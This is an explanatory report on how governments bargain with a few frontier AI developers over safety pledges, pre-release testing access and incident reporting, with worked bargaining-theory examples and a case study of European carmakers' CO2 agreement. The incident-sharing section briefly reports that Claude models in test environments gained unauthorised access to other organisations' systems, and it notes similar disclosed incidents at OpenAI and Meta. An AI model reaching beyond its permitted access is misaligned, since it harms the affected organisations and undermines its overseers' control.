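# How governments bargain with a few large AI developers over safety commitments and testing access

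## What do governments and AI developers bargain over?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. There are only a handful of them, and most are American. Since 2023, several governments have asked them for safety measures, most of which no law requires. The companies have agreed to some requests, accepted others only in part, and asked for favours of their own. Officials and executives therefore negotiate over matters that an agency would settle by writing a rule in older industries such as cars or medicines.

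### What governments ask for

The requests fall under three heads: safety commitments, testing access and incident sharing.

A safety commitment is a promise about how a company will build, guard or release its models. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for security flaws, partly with independent experts, invest in cybersecurity, and share information on risks with governments and each other, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). These public promises were voluntary, with no legal penalty written for breaking them. Signing such a promise is easier than keeping it, because tests and audits need staff and can delay a release. A company that quietly drops a public promise may also face a legal complaint that it misled its customers or investors.

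Testing access means what a developer gives outside testers: which version of the model, for how long, with which safeguards on or off, and with what information. Governments mostly want pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases the model. The obvious drawback for developers is delay, because a finished model earns little while it waits and a rival may release first. How much developers mind this delay became visible in June 2026, when US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on testing models with strong hacking abilities, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar draft. Lawyers at the firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the texts, which was that the signed order cut the government's maximum time with a model before release from 90 days to 30.

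The other large drawback of testing is that it can expose secrets. Testers want models without the safeguards that ordinary users face, so that they can find out what a model can do at its worst. The US government's testing centre said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that developers frequently hand over models with those safeguards reduced or removed. Such a copy would be more useful to a thief than the public one. The June order therefore attaches requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property to early access.

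A developer also risks an unfavourable decision about its model. The order concerns "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* quotes a critic who feared that officials could use such vague criteria against companies in conflict with the administration.

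Incident sharing means telling a government or other companies when a model has caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its permitted scope. The risks to the developer are mostly bad publicity and lawsuits. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models, running in test environments, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that reports incidents alone can look more careless than a competitor that keeps quiet, so developers have less reason to agree to this request individually than to any other.

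### What developers want in return

Legal certainty is the first priority for a company about to spend heavily on a new model. In the June order, Trump expressly disclaimed any intent to require licensing or clearance before release, so a developer that takes part keeps the final say over its launch date, at least formally. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine were less sure that participation would stay voluntary. They thought officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or to draw concessions from developers.

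Developers also want relief from the rules of American states and foreign governments, and Washington has offered help with both. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended withholding AI-related federal money from states with burdensome AI regulations, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order on a single national policy framework. The US centre that tests American models also has the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. However, the June order did not include relief from state law, so developers who accepted its testing scheme did not get that in exchange.

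Government contracts bring developers revenue and standing with other customers, and a government can withdraw them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and Trump and his defence secretary set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools across the government. Two lawsuits over the dispute were still unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Anthropic nonetheless renegotiated its testing agreement with the Commerce Department that spring, which shows that a developer can cooperate with one part of a government while fighting another.

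Developers also get security help, a less visible benefit. Government testers can work in classified settings and bring in weapons and espionage specialists whom a company could not easily hire. The June order also provides for a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would find and patch software flaws together.

Public trust is worth money to AI developers, whose customers read about rogue software agents. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories of a White House accord in September 2026 presented its controls as a way to give companies, customers and the public greater confidence in advanced AI. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the government's own testing centre more money and support, as the Associated Press reported in La Nación's *Staff at the US center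 for AI safety are reporting*. OpenAI probably wants this because a good test result reassures the public only if the tester is capable.

### Why a government cannot simply inspect

The Associated Press compared AI with cars. The US road-safety agency crashes vehicles carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI safety office that tried to work this way would face several obstacles.

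Governments do not have the developers' models. A developer keeps an unreleased model on computers it controls, and outsiders cannot buy a copy. After release, most customers can send the model questions but cannot inspect its inner workings or turn off its safeguards.

The US centre may not have the staff either. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 officials hired a director and removed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. Part of the difficulty is scientific, and money alone would not remove it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an AI agent booked the right flight,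 and so miss serious mistakes the agent made on the way. To catch these, testers need the full record of the agent's steps, which they would also have to request from the developer.

The last gap is legal power. The US centre has no permanent basis in statute. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) provided for a study of where the centre should sit within the Commerce Department and what additional authority it might need, so its sponsors had not decided what powers it should have. In Britain, staff and money have not made up for missing authority. Its institute is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates powerful models, yet Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's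 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

### Pledges, agreements and laws

Governments have three ways to get what they want from AI developers. One is a group pledge, in which several companies sign the same public text, as with the 2023 White House commitments and the accord of September 2026. A pledge is quick to arrange and easy to announce, but every signatory has to accept the wording.

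A bilateral agreement is negotiated between one government body and one developer, and usually covers testing and information. It can include details that no company would want made public, such as how a model without safeguards is handled, and its terms can differ between companies. The American agreements cover evaluation before and after release, joint research and information-sharing.

A law can carry penalties and binds even companies that never agreed to it. It is also slow to pass, and legislators must guess how the technology will have changed by the time the law applies. The instruments overlap in practice, because companies often sign a pledge partly because a law may follow if they do not. The 2026 accord's signatories acknowledged in its text that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into legislation.

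Three public bodies recur in these negotiations.

- **CAISI**, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) read as a sign of the new administration's stress on innovation. It became **CAISSI** in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". That October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
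- **UK AISI** is the British government's AI Security Institute, which until 2025 had the name AI Safety Institute. It tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and for the risk of misuse, and it depends on developers for access.
- **The AI Office** of the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. It differs from the other two in having a statute behind it.

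### How concentrated is the frontier?

Concentration is the degree to which frontier models come from a few companies. One rough way to measure it is to count the companies that governments invite. Seven companies signed a U.S. government commitment on AI safety in July 2023 (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023), and eight more joined that September (White House, 2023). The group was smaller in 2026, when five companies had testing agreements with CAISI in May and six signed the accord in September. Tom's Hardware counted the five as all the major American frontier labs.

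| Company | Pledge of July 2023 | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | no | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | yes |
| Nvidia | no | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | no | no |
| Inflection | yes | no | no |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. The other companies vary, partly because "leading AI company" can mean different things. A list based on models consists of companies that train their own frontier systems, and Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, hardly belongs on it. A list based on computing power includes Nvidia, along with Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres other developers rent. Government contracts give yet another ranking. In 2026, Anthropic was among the leaders by models while the administration was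 trying to remove its tools from federal agencies.

The choice of measure affects who a government thinks it must talk to. Officials who want to know what a new model can do need the company that trained it. If they want to slow or steer the whole industry, the owners of chips and data centres may be more useful partners. A large buyer has most influence over the firms that want to sell to it.

Concentration can be even greater at the level of a single model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it let only a small group of trusted partners use the model, and in June it added another 150 organisations. During those months, Anthropic alone decided who could use a tool that finds large numbers of unknown software flaws. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street soon after the announcement.

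Open-weight models weaken the reasons to bargain. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026, and CAISI could assess it without negotiating for access. But a pledge from six American companies does not restrict a model that is already on other people's machines. The less these models lag behind the best closed ones, the less a government gains from a bargain with the leading developers, and the less those developers have to offer.

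### The main negotiations, 2023 to 2026

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies join them.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in Britain and issue a declaration with 28 signatories, as MeriTalk recounts. Britain sets up its institute.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
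- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign the first US testing agreements.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act.
- **March 2026:** The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.
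- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **Before October 2026:** The administration blocks Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.
- **Early August 2026:** The White House completes its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.
- **September 2026:** The White House wants to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tests them, as Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports.
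- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, the term refers broadly to AI.
- **4 October 2026:** Trump puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
- **9 October 2026:** The task force says that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).
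- **12 October 2026:** Britain announces that its institute can again test models before release.
- **3 December 2026:** US officials and the accord's signatories set deadlines for its controls, running to 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

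## What does bargaining theory predict when there are only a few developers?

Economists have modelled deals among small numbers of parties since the 1950s, mostly ones involving unions, suppliers and polluting factories. Much of that work applies to frontier AI, where governments and developers can both gain from a deal and neither can easily force one on the other. The worked numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured what a month of testing access is worth to a government or what it costs a developer. They can show only which way an outcome moves when one condition changes.

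### Splitting the gains

Economists usually start from a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Suppose a testing agreement between one government and one developer creates a total value of 100. Officials learn what a new model can do, and the developer gets security advice and more trust from customers. Each side also has a fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. The government could study only models already on sale, which is worth 20 to it. The developer could release its model untested, which is worth 40 to it. The fallbacks add up to 60, so the agreement creates a surplus of 40.

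Under Nash's rule, each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus. The government gets 20 + 20 = 40 and the developer gets 40 + 20 = 60.

Nash derived the even split from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, for example that it wastes no value and treats identical parties the same. He proved that only one division meets them all, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the government's share is x, that product is (x − 20)(60 − x), which is largest at x = 40. An even split of the surplus requires that one side can transfer value to the other. In AI talks, the sides usually do this through other terms of the deal, such as contracts or lighter rules, rather than in cash.

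The developer gets the larger share here only because its fallback is better. Suppose the government can credibly threaten export controls on the developer's models, or some other measure that would leave the developer with 10 if the talks failed. The surplus rises to 70 and the split becomes 55 for the government and 45 for the developer, so the government gains 15 without carrying out the threat.

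If the developer's fallback is again 40 but the government has no other supplier of a comparable model to study, the government's fallback drops to 5. The surplus is then 55, and the government gets 32.5 while the developer gets 67.5.

| Situation | Government's fallback | Developer's fallback | Government gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Threat against the developer | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
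| No other supplier | 5 | 40 | 32.5 | 67.5 |

Each point that a party loses from its fallback costs it half a point in the final deal.

This rule counts every fallback in full, which can mislead. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared the rule with a more realistic process in which the parties take turns making offers. The two approaches lead to nearly the same split if the analyst chooses the right fallback. If the parties settle because they are impatient, the right fallback is what each side earns during the talks. If they settle because they fear a breakdown, it is what each would have after one.

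An option to walk away works differently. Suppose that neither side earns anything during the talks, and that the developer could move to another country, where its position would be worth 40. An even split of 100 gives it 50, so a threat to leave would be a bluff that the government can ignore, and cutting the option's value from 40 to 10 would change nothing. The option affects the deal only if it is worth more than 50, and then the developer gets just enough to keep it from leaving. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this prediction on real bargainers and found it did well against the conventional rule.

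A developer without a testing agreement can usually keep selling its models, so its 40 is income it earns during the talks, and Nash's rule fits. A threat to move abroad should count for much less, unless the developer would be better off there.

A government's patience and bargaining costs also affect the deal it gets. *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy* models a state negotiating emission cuts with industry, and finds that the state does better when it discounts the future less and has lower bargaining costs. An understaffed testing centre, or a minister who needs an announcement before a summit, is at a disadvantage on both counts.

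### The threat of a law

A government can lower a developer's fallback mainly through the legislative threat, the prospect of a binding law if voluntary arrangements fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a law that would cost the industry 100, so the expected cost is 30. If a voluntary commitment would prevent the law, an industry that cares only about expected cost will accept any commitment that costs it up to 30.

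The threat of a law could also cause the earlier drop in the developer's fallback. If there is only one developer, a law with an expected cost of 30 lowers its fallback from 40 to 10 and its share of the deal from 60 to 45. The developer loses 15, half of the law's expected cost, because the two sides share what they save by avoiding the law.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled bargaining between a regulator and one polluter. They found that a mutually beneficial deal always exists, and that the deal is generally stricter when legislation is more likely. Explaining why a deal is always possible requires knowing both the strictest deal the developer would accept and the most lenient one the government would accept. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) set out both limits in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*.

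Suppose a developer can take up to ten safety steps. Each step brings the public a benefit of 20, but each costs the developer more than the last: one step costs 1, two cost 4 in total, five cost 25 and ten cost 100. A proposed law would require all ten steps and has a 30% chance of passing.

- The developer will agree to five steps, because 25 is less than its expected cost of 30. It will refuse six, which cost 36.
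- The government looks at the net gain to society. The law would bring 200 − 100 = 100, and a 30% chance of that is worth 30. Two certain steps bring 40 − 4 = 36, so the government would settle for two.

Both sides prefer any deal between two and five steps to gambling on the law. Nash's rule picks four.

The government's limit drops further if passing a law takes effort. If the fight in the legislature reduces the government's payoff by 12, the gamble is worth only 18, and the government will accept a single step with a net gain of 19. A developer that knows an agency wants to avoid the legislative process will therefore offer weak pledges, and the agency will accept them.

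Developers can also act before anyone asks. If a developer takes two steps on its own, society already has 36 of the possible 100. The law would then add only 64, so the regulator has less reason to fight for it. Fleckinger and Glachant show that this early restraint makes society better off if legislation is the regulator's only tool. If a voluntary deal comes next, however, society ends up worse off, because the weaker threat of legislation leads to a weaker deal. This result holds only if the regulator can influence how likely the law is to pass. If it can influence only how strict the law is, early restraint makes no difference. Still, a developer that publishes its own safety policy before the talks begin may be securing a gentler deal, whatever its other motives.

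Some evidence suggests that firms respond to threats of this kind. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used rising membership in conservation groups as a proxy for a growing threat of regulation, and found that it led firms to release fewer toxic chemicals. This fits the theory, but membership could also reflect customers' preference for clean products, so firms may have been responding to demand rather than to the threat of regulation.

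The main weakness of the simplest model is that it treats the 30% chance of a law as fixed. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) makes this assumption, but companies lobby to change the odds. Suppose a lobbying campaign costing 5 cuts the chance of the law from 30% to 15%. The industry will now accept a voluntary burden of at most 15, so its total cost, including lobbying, is at most 20, where before it might have been 30. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats the law's probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest.

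Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is more sceptical. He suggests that voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a binding measure impossible. In such cases, the programmes offer firms modest technical help and good publicity. If he is right, a new pledge can be a sign that the threat of legislation has failed. A government's willingness to sign pledges is then poor evidence of its strength, and one has to look at whether a law was ever likely.

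### Who signs and who stays out

When there are several firms, each would prefer that the others do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies a regulator who sets one emissions target for a whole industry and taxes every firm if the industry misses it.

In the two-firm example, if neither firm volunteers to cut emissions, the tax leaves each with a profit of 64. If both volunteer, each earns 96. If only one volunteers, it has to make the whole cut and earns 84, while the other earns 100. Each firm therefore earns more by staying out if its rival volunteers (100 rather than 96) and by volunteering if its rival refuses (84 rather than 64). As a result, exactly one firm volunteers, but the theory cannot predict which.

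The same logic applies with five developers. Suppose a law costing each of them 20 is certain to pass unless the industry meets a safety target on its own. Meeting the target costs 72 in total, and the signatories split that cost equally.

| Number of signatories | Cost to each signatory | Better than the law (20 each)? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.4 | yes |
| 4 | 18 | yes |
| 3 | 24 | no |

Three developers would prefer the law to meeting the target by themselves, so four must sign the pledge to prevent the law. Once four have signed, the fifth saves 14.4 by free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit of the others' commitments without bearing the cost of its own. None of the four can gain by doing the same, because if one left, the pledge would collapse, the law would pass, and that developer's cost would rise from 18 to 20. Dawson and Segerson prove that, among identical firms, the only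 stable group that meets the target is the smallest one for which meeting it is worthwhile.

Nobody signing can also be a stable outcome. A developer that signed alone would bear the full cost of 72, so each waits for the others and the government imposes the law on all of them. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this, since the outcome with four signatures leaves no firm worse off and some better off. Their expectation is more plausible for five companies whose executives know each other than for an industry of five hundred.

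This model assumes that participants can make up for a free rider, which is too optimistic for AI. If one factory free-rides, the participating factories cut their emissions more, so the target is still met, but at a higher cost. An AI developer cannot make up for a rival's untested model by having its own model tested more. Developers also differ, and the one that stays out may be the one whose models most need testing.

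Other firms sign and then do very little. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) mentions an American climate programme in which some electric utilities achieved substantial results while others offered only "symbolic cooperation". Most voluntary agreements have no penalty for firms that do this, and some provide no way to identify them.

A minimum participation rule, under which a pledge lapses unless enough firms join, can bring in firms that would otherwise refuse to sign. Brau and Carraro find that when signatories gain more than outsiders but outsiders still gain something, an agreement can hold only with such a rule. If the five developers' pledge is void without all five signatures, the fifth faces a cost of 14.4 if it signs and 20 if it doesn't, so it signs. But the other four would still rather go ahead without it, at a cost of 18 each,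 than face the law at 20. If the fifth developer guesses that they would drop the rule at the last moment, it stays out.

### One deal or several

Developers can take a common position towards a government, or each can make its own deal. Two groups of workers face the same choice when they decide whether to form one union or two. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found that the groups organise jointly if the employer can use one in place of the other, and separately if they are complements, so that each is worth more when the other is also at work.

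Putting numbers on this for AI requires a rule for several deals at once. Economists often assume that each pair splits the surplus from its own deal, expecting all the other deals to go through. Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*, found conditions under which back-and-forth offers among many firms lead to this result. For simplicity, we assume that there are two developers and that all fallbacks are zero.

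When two developers are substitutes, the second adds less value than the first. For example, one developer's participation might be worth 80 to the government, and both together 100. If the government negotiates with each separately, it expects the other to participate anyway, so each developer adds only 20 and gets half of that, or 10. The two developers together receive 20 and the government keeps 80. If the developers negotiate as one, the government must choose between 100 and nothing, and the developers get 50 between them.

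With complements, one developer's participation is worth only 20, but both together are still worth 100. Each developer now adds 80 to the value of the other's participation, and gets half of that, 40. Separate deals give the developers 80 in total and leave the government with 20. A joint deal would again give the developers 50, so this time they lose by bargaining together.

| Case | Value of one developer | Value of both | Developers' total from separate deals | Developers' total from a joint deal |
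|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 80 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Complements | 20 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

The exact figures depend on the bargaining rule. Inderst and Wey (2003), in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries*, study negotiations that lead to the Shapley value, which pays each party what it adds on average across every order in which the parties could join. With the numbers above, separate deals would then give the developers 40 if they are substitutes and 60 if they are complements. The gap is smaller, but developers should still join forces only when they are substitutes.

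Whether developers are substitutes or complements in bargaining over testing access depends on what the government wants from the tests. If officials mainly want to learn how capable the best models are and to train their own testers, the developers are substitutes. Officials could learn most of what they want from one or two leading companies' models, and a third would add little. If officials want to keep any dangerous model from being released untested, the developers are complements, because testing four companies' models does little to achieve this if a fifth releases an untested model that helps people attack power grids.

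Pledges to hold back a risky product also look more like complements, because a rival that has not signed can sell one instead. Incident sharing falls in between. One company's report can warn all the others about a fault they share, but the most serious incident may go unreported.

The government should want separate deals when developers are substitutes and one joint deal when they are complements, the reverse of what the developers should want. The American record loosely fits this prediction, since developers have signed testing agreements separately and pledges as a group. But the need for secrecy alone could explain why the testing agreements are separate.

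Separate deals can also break down when every developer is essential. Suppose an arrangement is worth 100 if all three developers take part and nothing otherwise. Each developer can argue that its signature is worth the full 100, and each expects half of that. The government would have to give them 150 in total to gain 100, so it signs nothing. This hold-out problem gets worse as the government needs consent from more developers. It also gives a government that wants to test every model a good reason to prefer a law, which doesn't require the developers' consent.

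### Waiting for the testers

A testing window, the time government testers have with a finished model before its release, also creates a problem between the developers. Suppose two developers have new models ready. If both wait for the tests, each gains 4, because customers trust the results and neither developer falls behind. If one waits and the other releases at once, the first loses 10 and the second gains 5. If neither waits, both get 0.

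| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 4 each | developer −10, rival 5 |
| **Developer releases** | developer 5, rival −10 | 0 each |

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to release a model or wait. If its rival waits, a developer's payoff is 5 for releasing and 4 for waiting. If its rival releases, its payoff is 0 for releasing and −10 for waiting. Releasing is better in both cases, so both developers release and get 0, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that both must wait does not solve it without a penalty, because each developer would agree to the rule and then break it.

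A fine, the loss of a government contract, or customers who avoid untested models could reduce the gain from releasing alone from 5 to 3. Waiting would then be better if the rival waits (4 versus 3), but releasing would still be better if the rival releases (0 versus −10). This turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each developer wants to do whatever the other does and the outcome is stable whether both wait or both release.

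Coordination can still fail, because a developer that waits alone loses so much. A developer that thinks its rival will wait with probability p expects 4p − 10(1 − p) from waiting and 3p from releasing. Waiting is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Few executives are that sure of what a competitor will do. A common rule can give them that confidence if both developers know that the same window applies to both and that each would see the other break it. Each can then expect the other to wait. The rule does not have to force anyone, because obeying it is in each developer's interest when the other obeys.

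A developer that waits alone for a few weeks loses fewer customers than one that waits for months. If its loss is 3 instead of 10, it needs to be only 75% sure that its rival will wait too. Shorter testing windows are therefore easier to agree on, but testers find less in them, so the 4 that each developer gains when both wait may shrink. Windows of 90, 30 and 14 days all came up in the American talks of 2026, and a developer's view of them would depend partly on how far it trusted its rivals to wait.

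### Where the models fail

All these examples assume that both sides know the numbers. In practice, the developer knows far more than the government about its model and the cost of a delay. Suppose early access is worth 60 to the government, which must offer something in return. A delay costs the developer either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which.

An offer of 50 always succeeds and leaves the government with a gain of 10. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and leaves a gain of 50 when it does, for an average of 25. The government will therefore offer 10, and half the time the talks will fail even though a deal was possible. A developer whose real cost is 10 also has a reason to claim that it is 50. This may be one of the better arguments for giving governments technical staff who can tell when a company is exaggerating.

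Another assumption is that the parties keep their promises. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) studies regulators who cannot legally enforce what firms have agreed to, as is usual in AI. Governments' promises are also unreliable, since American officials cannot bind Congress, the states or the next president. Suppose a law would cost the industry 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. If signing a pledge only lowers that chance to 20%, the pledge is worth 10 to the industry, rather than the 30 it would be worth if it ruled the law out, and the industry will offer correspondingly less.

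The delay game above is played once, but the same companies release new models every few months. Repetition makes waiting easier to sustain, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after one developer releases early, its rival never waits again. The developer that releases early gains 1 now (5 instead of 4) but loses 4 in every later round. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as each round matters at least a fifth as much as the one before it. This condition is easy to meet in most industries, but it could fail in AI if executives believe that one release might decide the whole race, because later rounds would then hardly matter.

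Repeated bargaining affects governments as well. If a government uses a threat to extract a very harsh deal, the developer may be less forthcoming with its next model. Developers will also eventually stop believing a government that never carries out its threats.

Finally, a government in these models is a single actor with a single aim, usually the welfare of society. Real governments are divided, as Anthropic's dealings with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon showed. Nash's rule predicts that a developer with a worse fallback will concede more, but it does not cover cases where one department worsens the fallback and another negotiates. The developer might concede more to the second department to gain an ally in government. It might equally offer less because it decides that a deal with one department gives no protection from the others. Some officials may also care more about beating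 foreign competitors than about testing, and would value access less than the examples assume.

### What concentration changes

A few developers are easier to coordinate and monitor than many. In the delay game, a developer waits only if it is at least 91% sure that its rivals will too. Suppose that it is 95% sure each rival will wait, and that a single early release removes the benefit of waiting for everyone else. With one rival, the developer waits. With four, the chance that all of them wait falls to 81%, so it releases. A small office can also monitor the releases of five companies, but not those of fifty.

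When there are only a few developers, each is harder to replace. Suppose there is one developer, its participation is worth 80, and neither side gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule gives each side 40. Now add a second developer that is a close substitute, also worth 80 alone, so that the two together are worth 100. If they bargain separately, each adds only 20 to what the other provides and keeps half of that, which leaves the government with 80. If a merger or bankruptcy then left a single developer worth 80, the government's gain would fall by half, to 40.

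Small groups are also better at lobbying, for the same reason they are better at keeping pledges. The campaign that costs 5 and lowers the chance of a law from 30% to 15% saves the industry an expected 15. With five equal developers, each saves 3, so none would pay for the campaign alone. With two, each saves 7.5, so either would pay for it even if the other contributed nothing. The threat of legislation may therefore be weakest in the most concentrated industries, even though a government could most easily hold companies to a deal there.

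The net effect depends on how many developers the government needs. Having only a few helps if all of them must take part, because fewer can hold out. If the government needs only one or two good partners, it is better off with many developers to choose from.

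## What happened when governments bargained with other concentrated industries?

European carmakers, American nuclear operators, chemical companies and Boeing all took on safety or environmental work that a government could have ordered or done itself. These bargains with governments ran for years, and outsiders could check at least some of the results. Because none was a controlled experiment, their effects are hard to separate from those of oil prices, new technology or regulators acting at the same time.

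### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Environment ministers wanted to cut that to 120 g/km by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, could propose a binding directive or seek a voluntary agreement with ACEA, the European carmakers' association. Its industry department favoured an agreement, while its environment department preferred taxes and other formal measures.

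Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, reconstructed the talks from the private archives of the French carmaker PSA. ACEA opened in 1997 by offering 155 g/km by 2005. The offer was based on an emissions test that the EU had just replaced, and was equivalent to 169 g/km on the new test. The Commission dismissed this as business as usual and warned that if the talks failed, legislators would divide the targets among the companies.

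The carmakers could not agree on a reply. PSA and Renault sold mostly small cars and wanted an absolute limit. Porsche, Daimler-Benz and BMW wanted percentage cuts, which would let a maker of heavy cars stay well above the average. The German carmakers' association began discussing its own formula with the Commission. Ford leaked the document, and a PSA executive who read it called it a betrayal.

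The two sides reached a deal because EU governments had given the talks until March 1998, after which the Commission was to propose a directive. In February, Commission officials showed the companies possible measures, including fines and trade bans, and told them that 140 g/km was the weakest target the Commission would accept. The companies were more afraid of the European Parliament, which could amend a directive and had talked of 90 g/km. Three weeks later, ACEA offered 140 g/km.

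As a harsh law became more likely, the cut that the industry would accept rose from 9.5% to 25%, roughly as the legislative-threat model predicts. The model explains the government's side less well. Milor found that the Commission's industry department had told ACEA early on that it might give up the 120 g/km goal, and that the department used the fear of Parliament to get an agreement under its own control. Ministers who had asked for 120 g/km therefore got 140, and Parliament had no vote. Milor's evidence comes from the companies, whose executives had reason to describe themselves as cornered, but the change in their offer is hard to explain without the threat.

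The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) sets out the terms agreed with ACEA, the European carmakers' association. Eleven companies backed a promise to cut their cars' average CO2 emissions to 140 g/km by 2008. For 2003 they gave a range of 165 to 170 g/km, which they expressly called an estimate, not a commitment. The Commission said it would consider binding legislation if they missed either figure. ACEA assumed that no new rules on cars' CO2 emissions would follow while it kept its promise.

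The 140 g/km target applied to the eleven companies collectively, with no individual targets. The Commission also agreed not to mention individual companies' results in its official reports. In 1997 the carmakers had secretly divided up their first offer among themselves, but in 1998 the makers of small cars refused to go below 140 g/km so that makers of large cars could stay above it. Rather than risk a directive, the carmakers left open how to divide the target. Each company could therefore free-ride on the other ten without the public learning that it had.

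The Commission dealt more firmly with carmakers outside ACEA. Japanese and Korean companies had not taken part in the talks and would have preferred a 25% cut, which was easier for them to meet than 140 g/km. The Commission told them to volunteer for the same target or face a directive, and they accepted the target with a deadline of 2009.

The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives the results for each association.

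| Average for new cars, g/km | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European association (ACEA) | 170.4 | 163.7 | 160.8 | 153.3 |
| Japanese association | 180.9 | 173.3 | 162.5 | 154.8 |
| Korean association | 185.5 | 180.0 | 165.4 | 150.8 |

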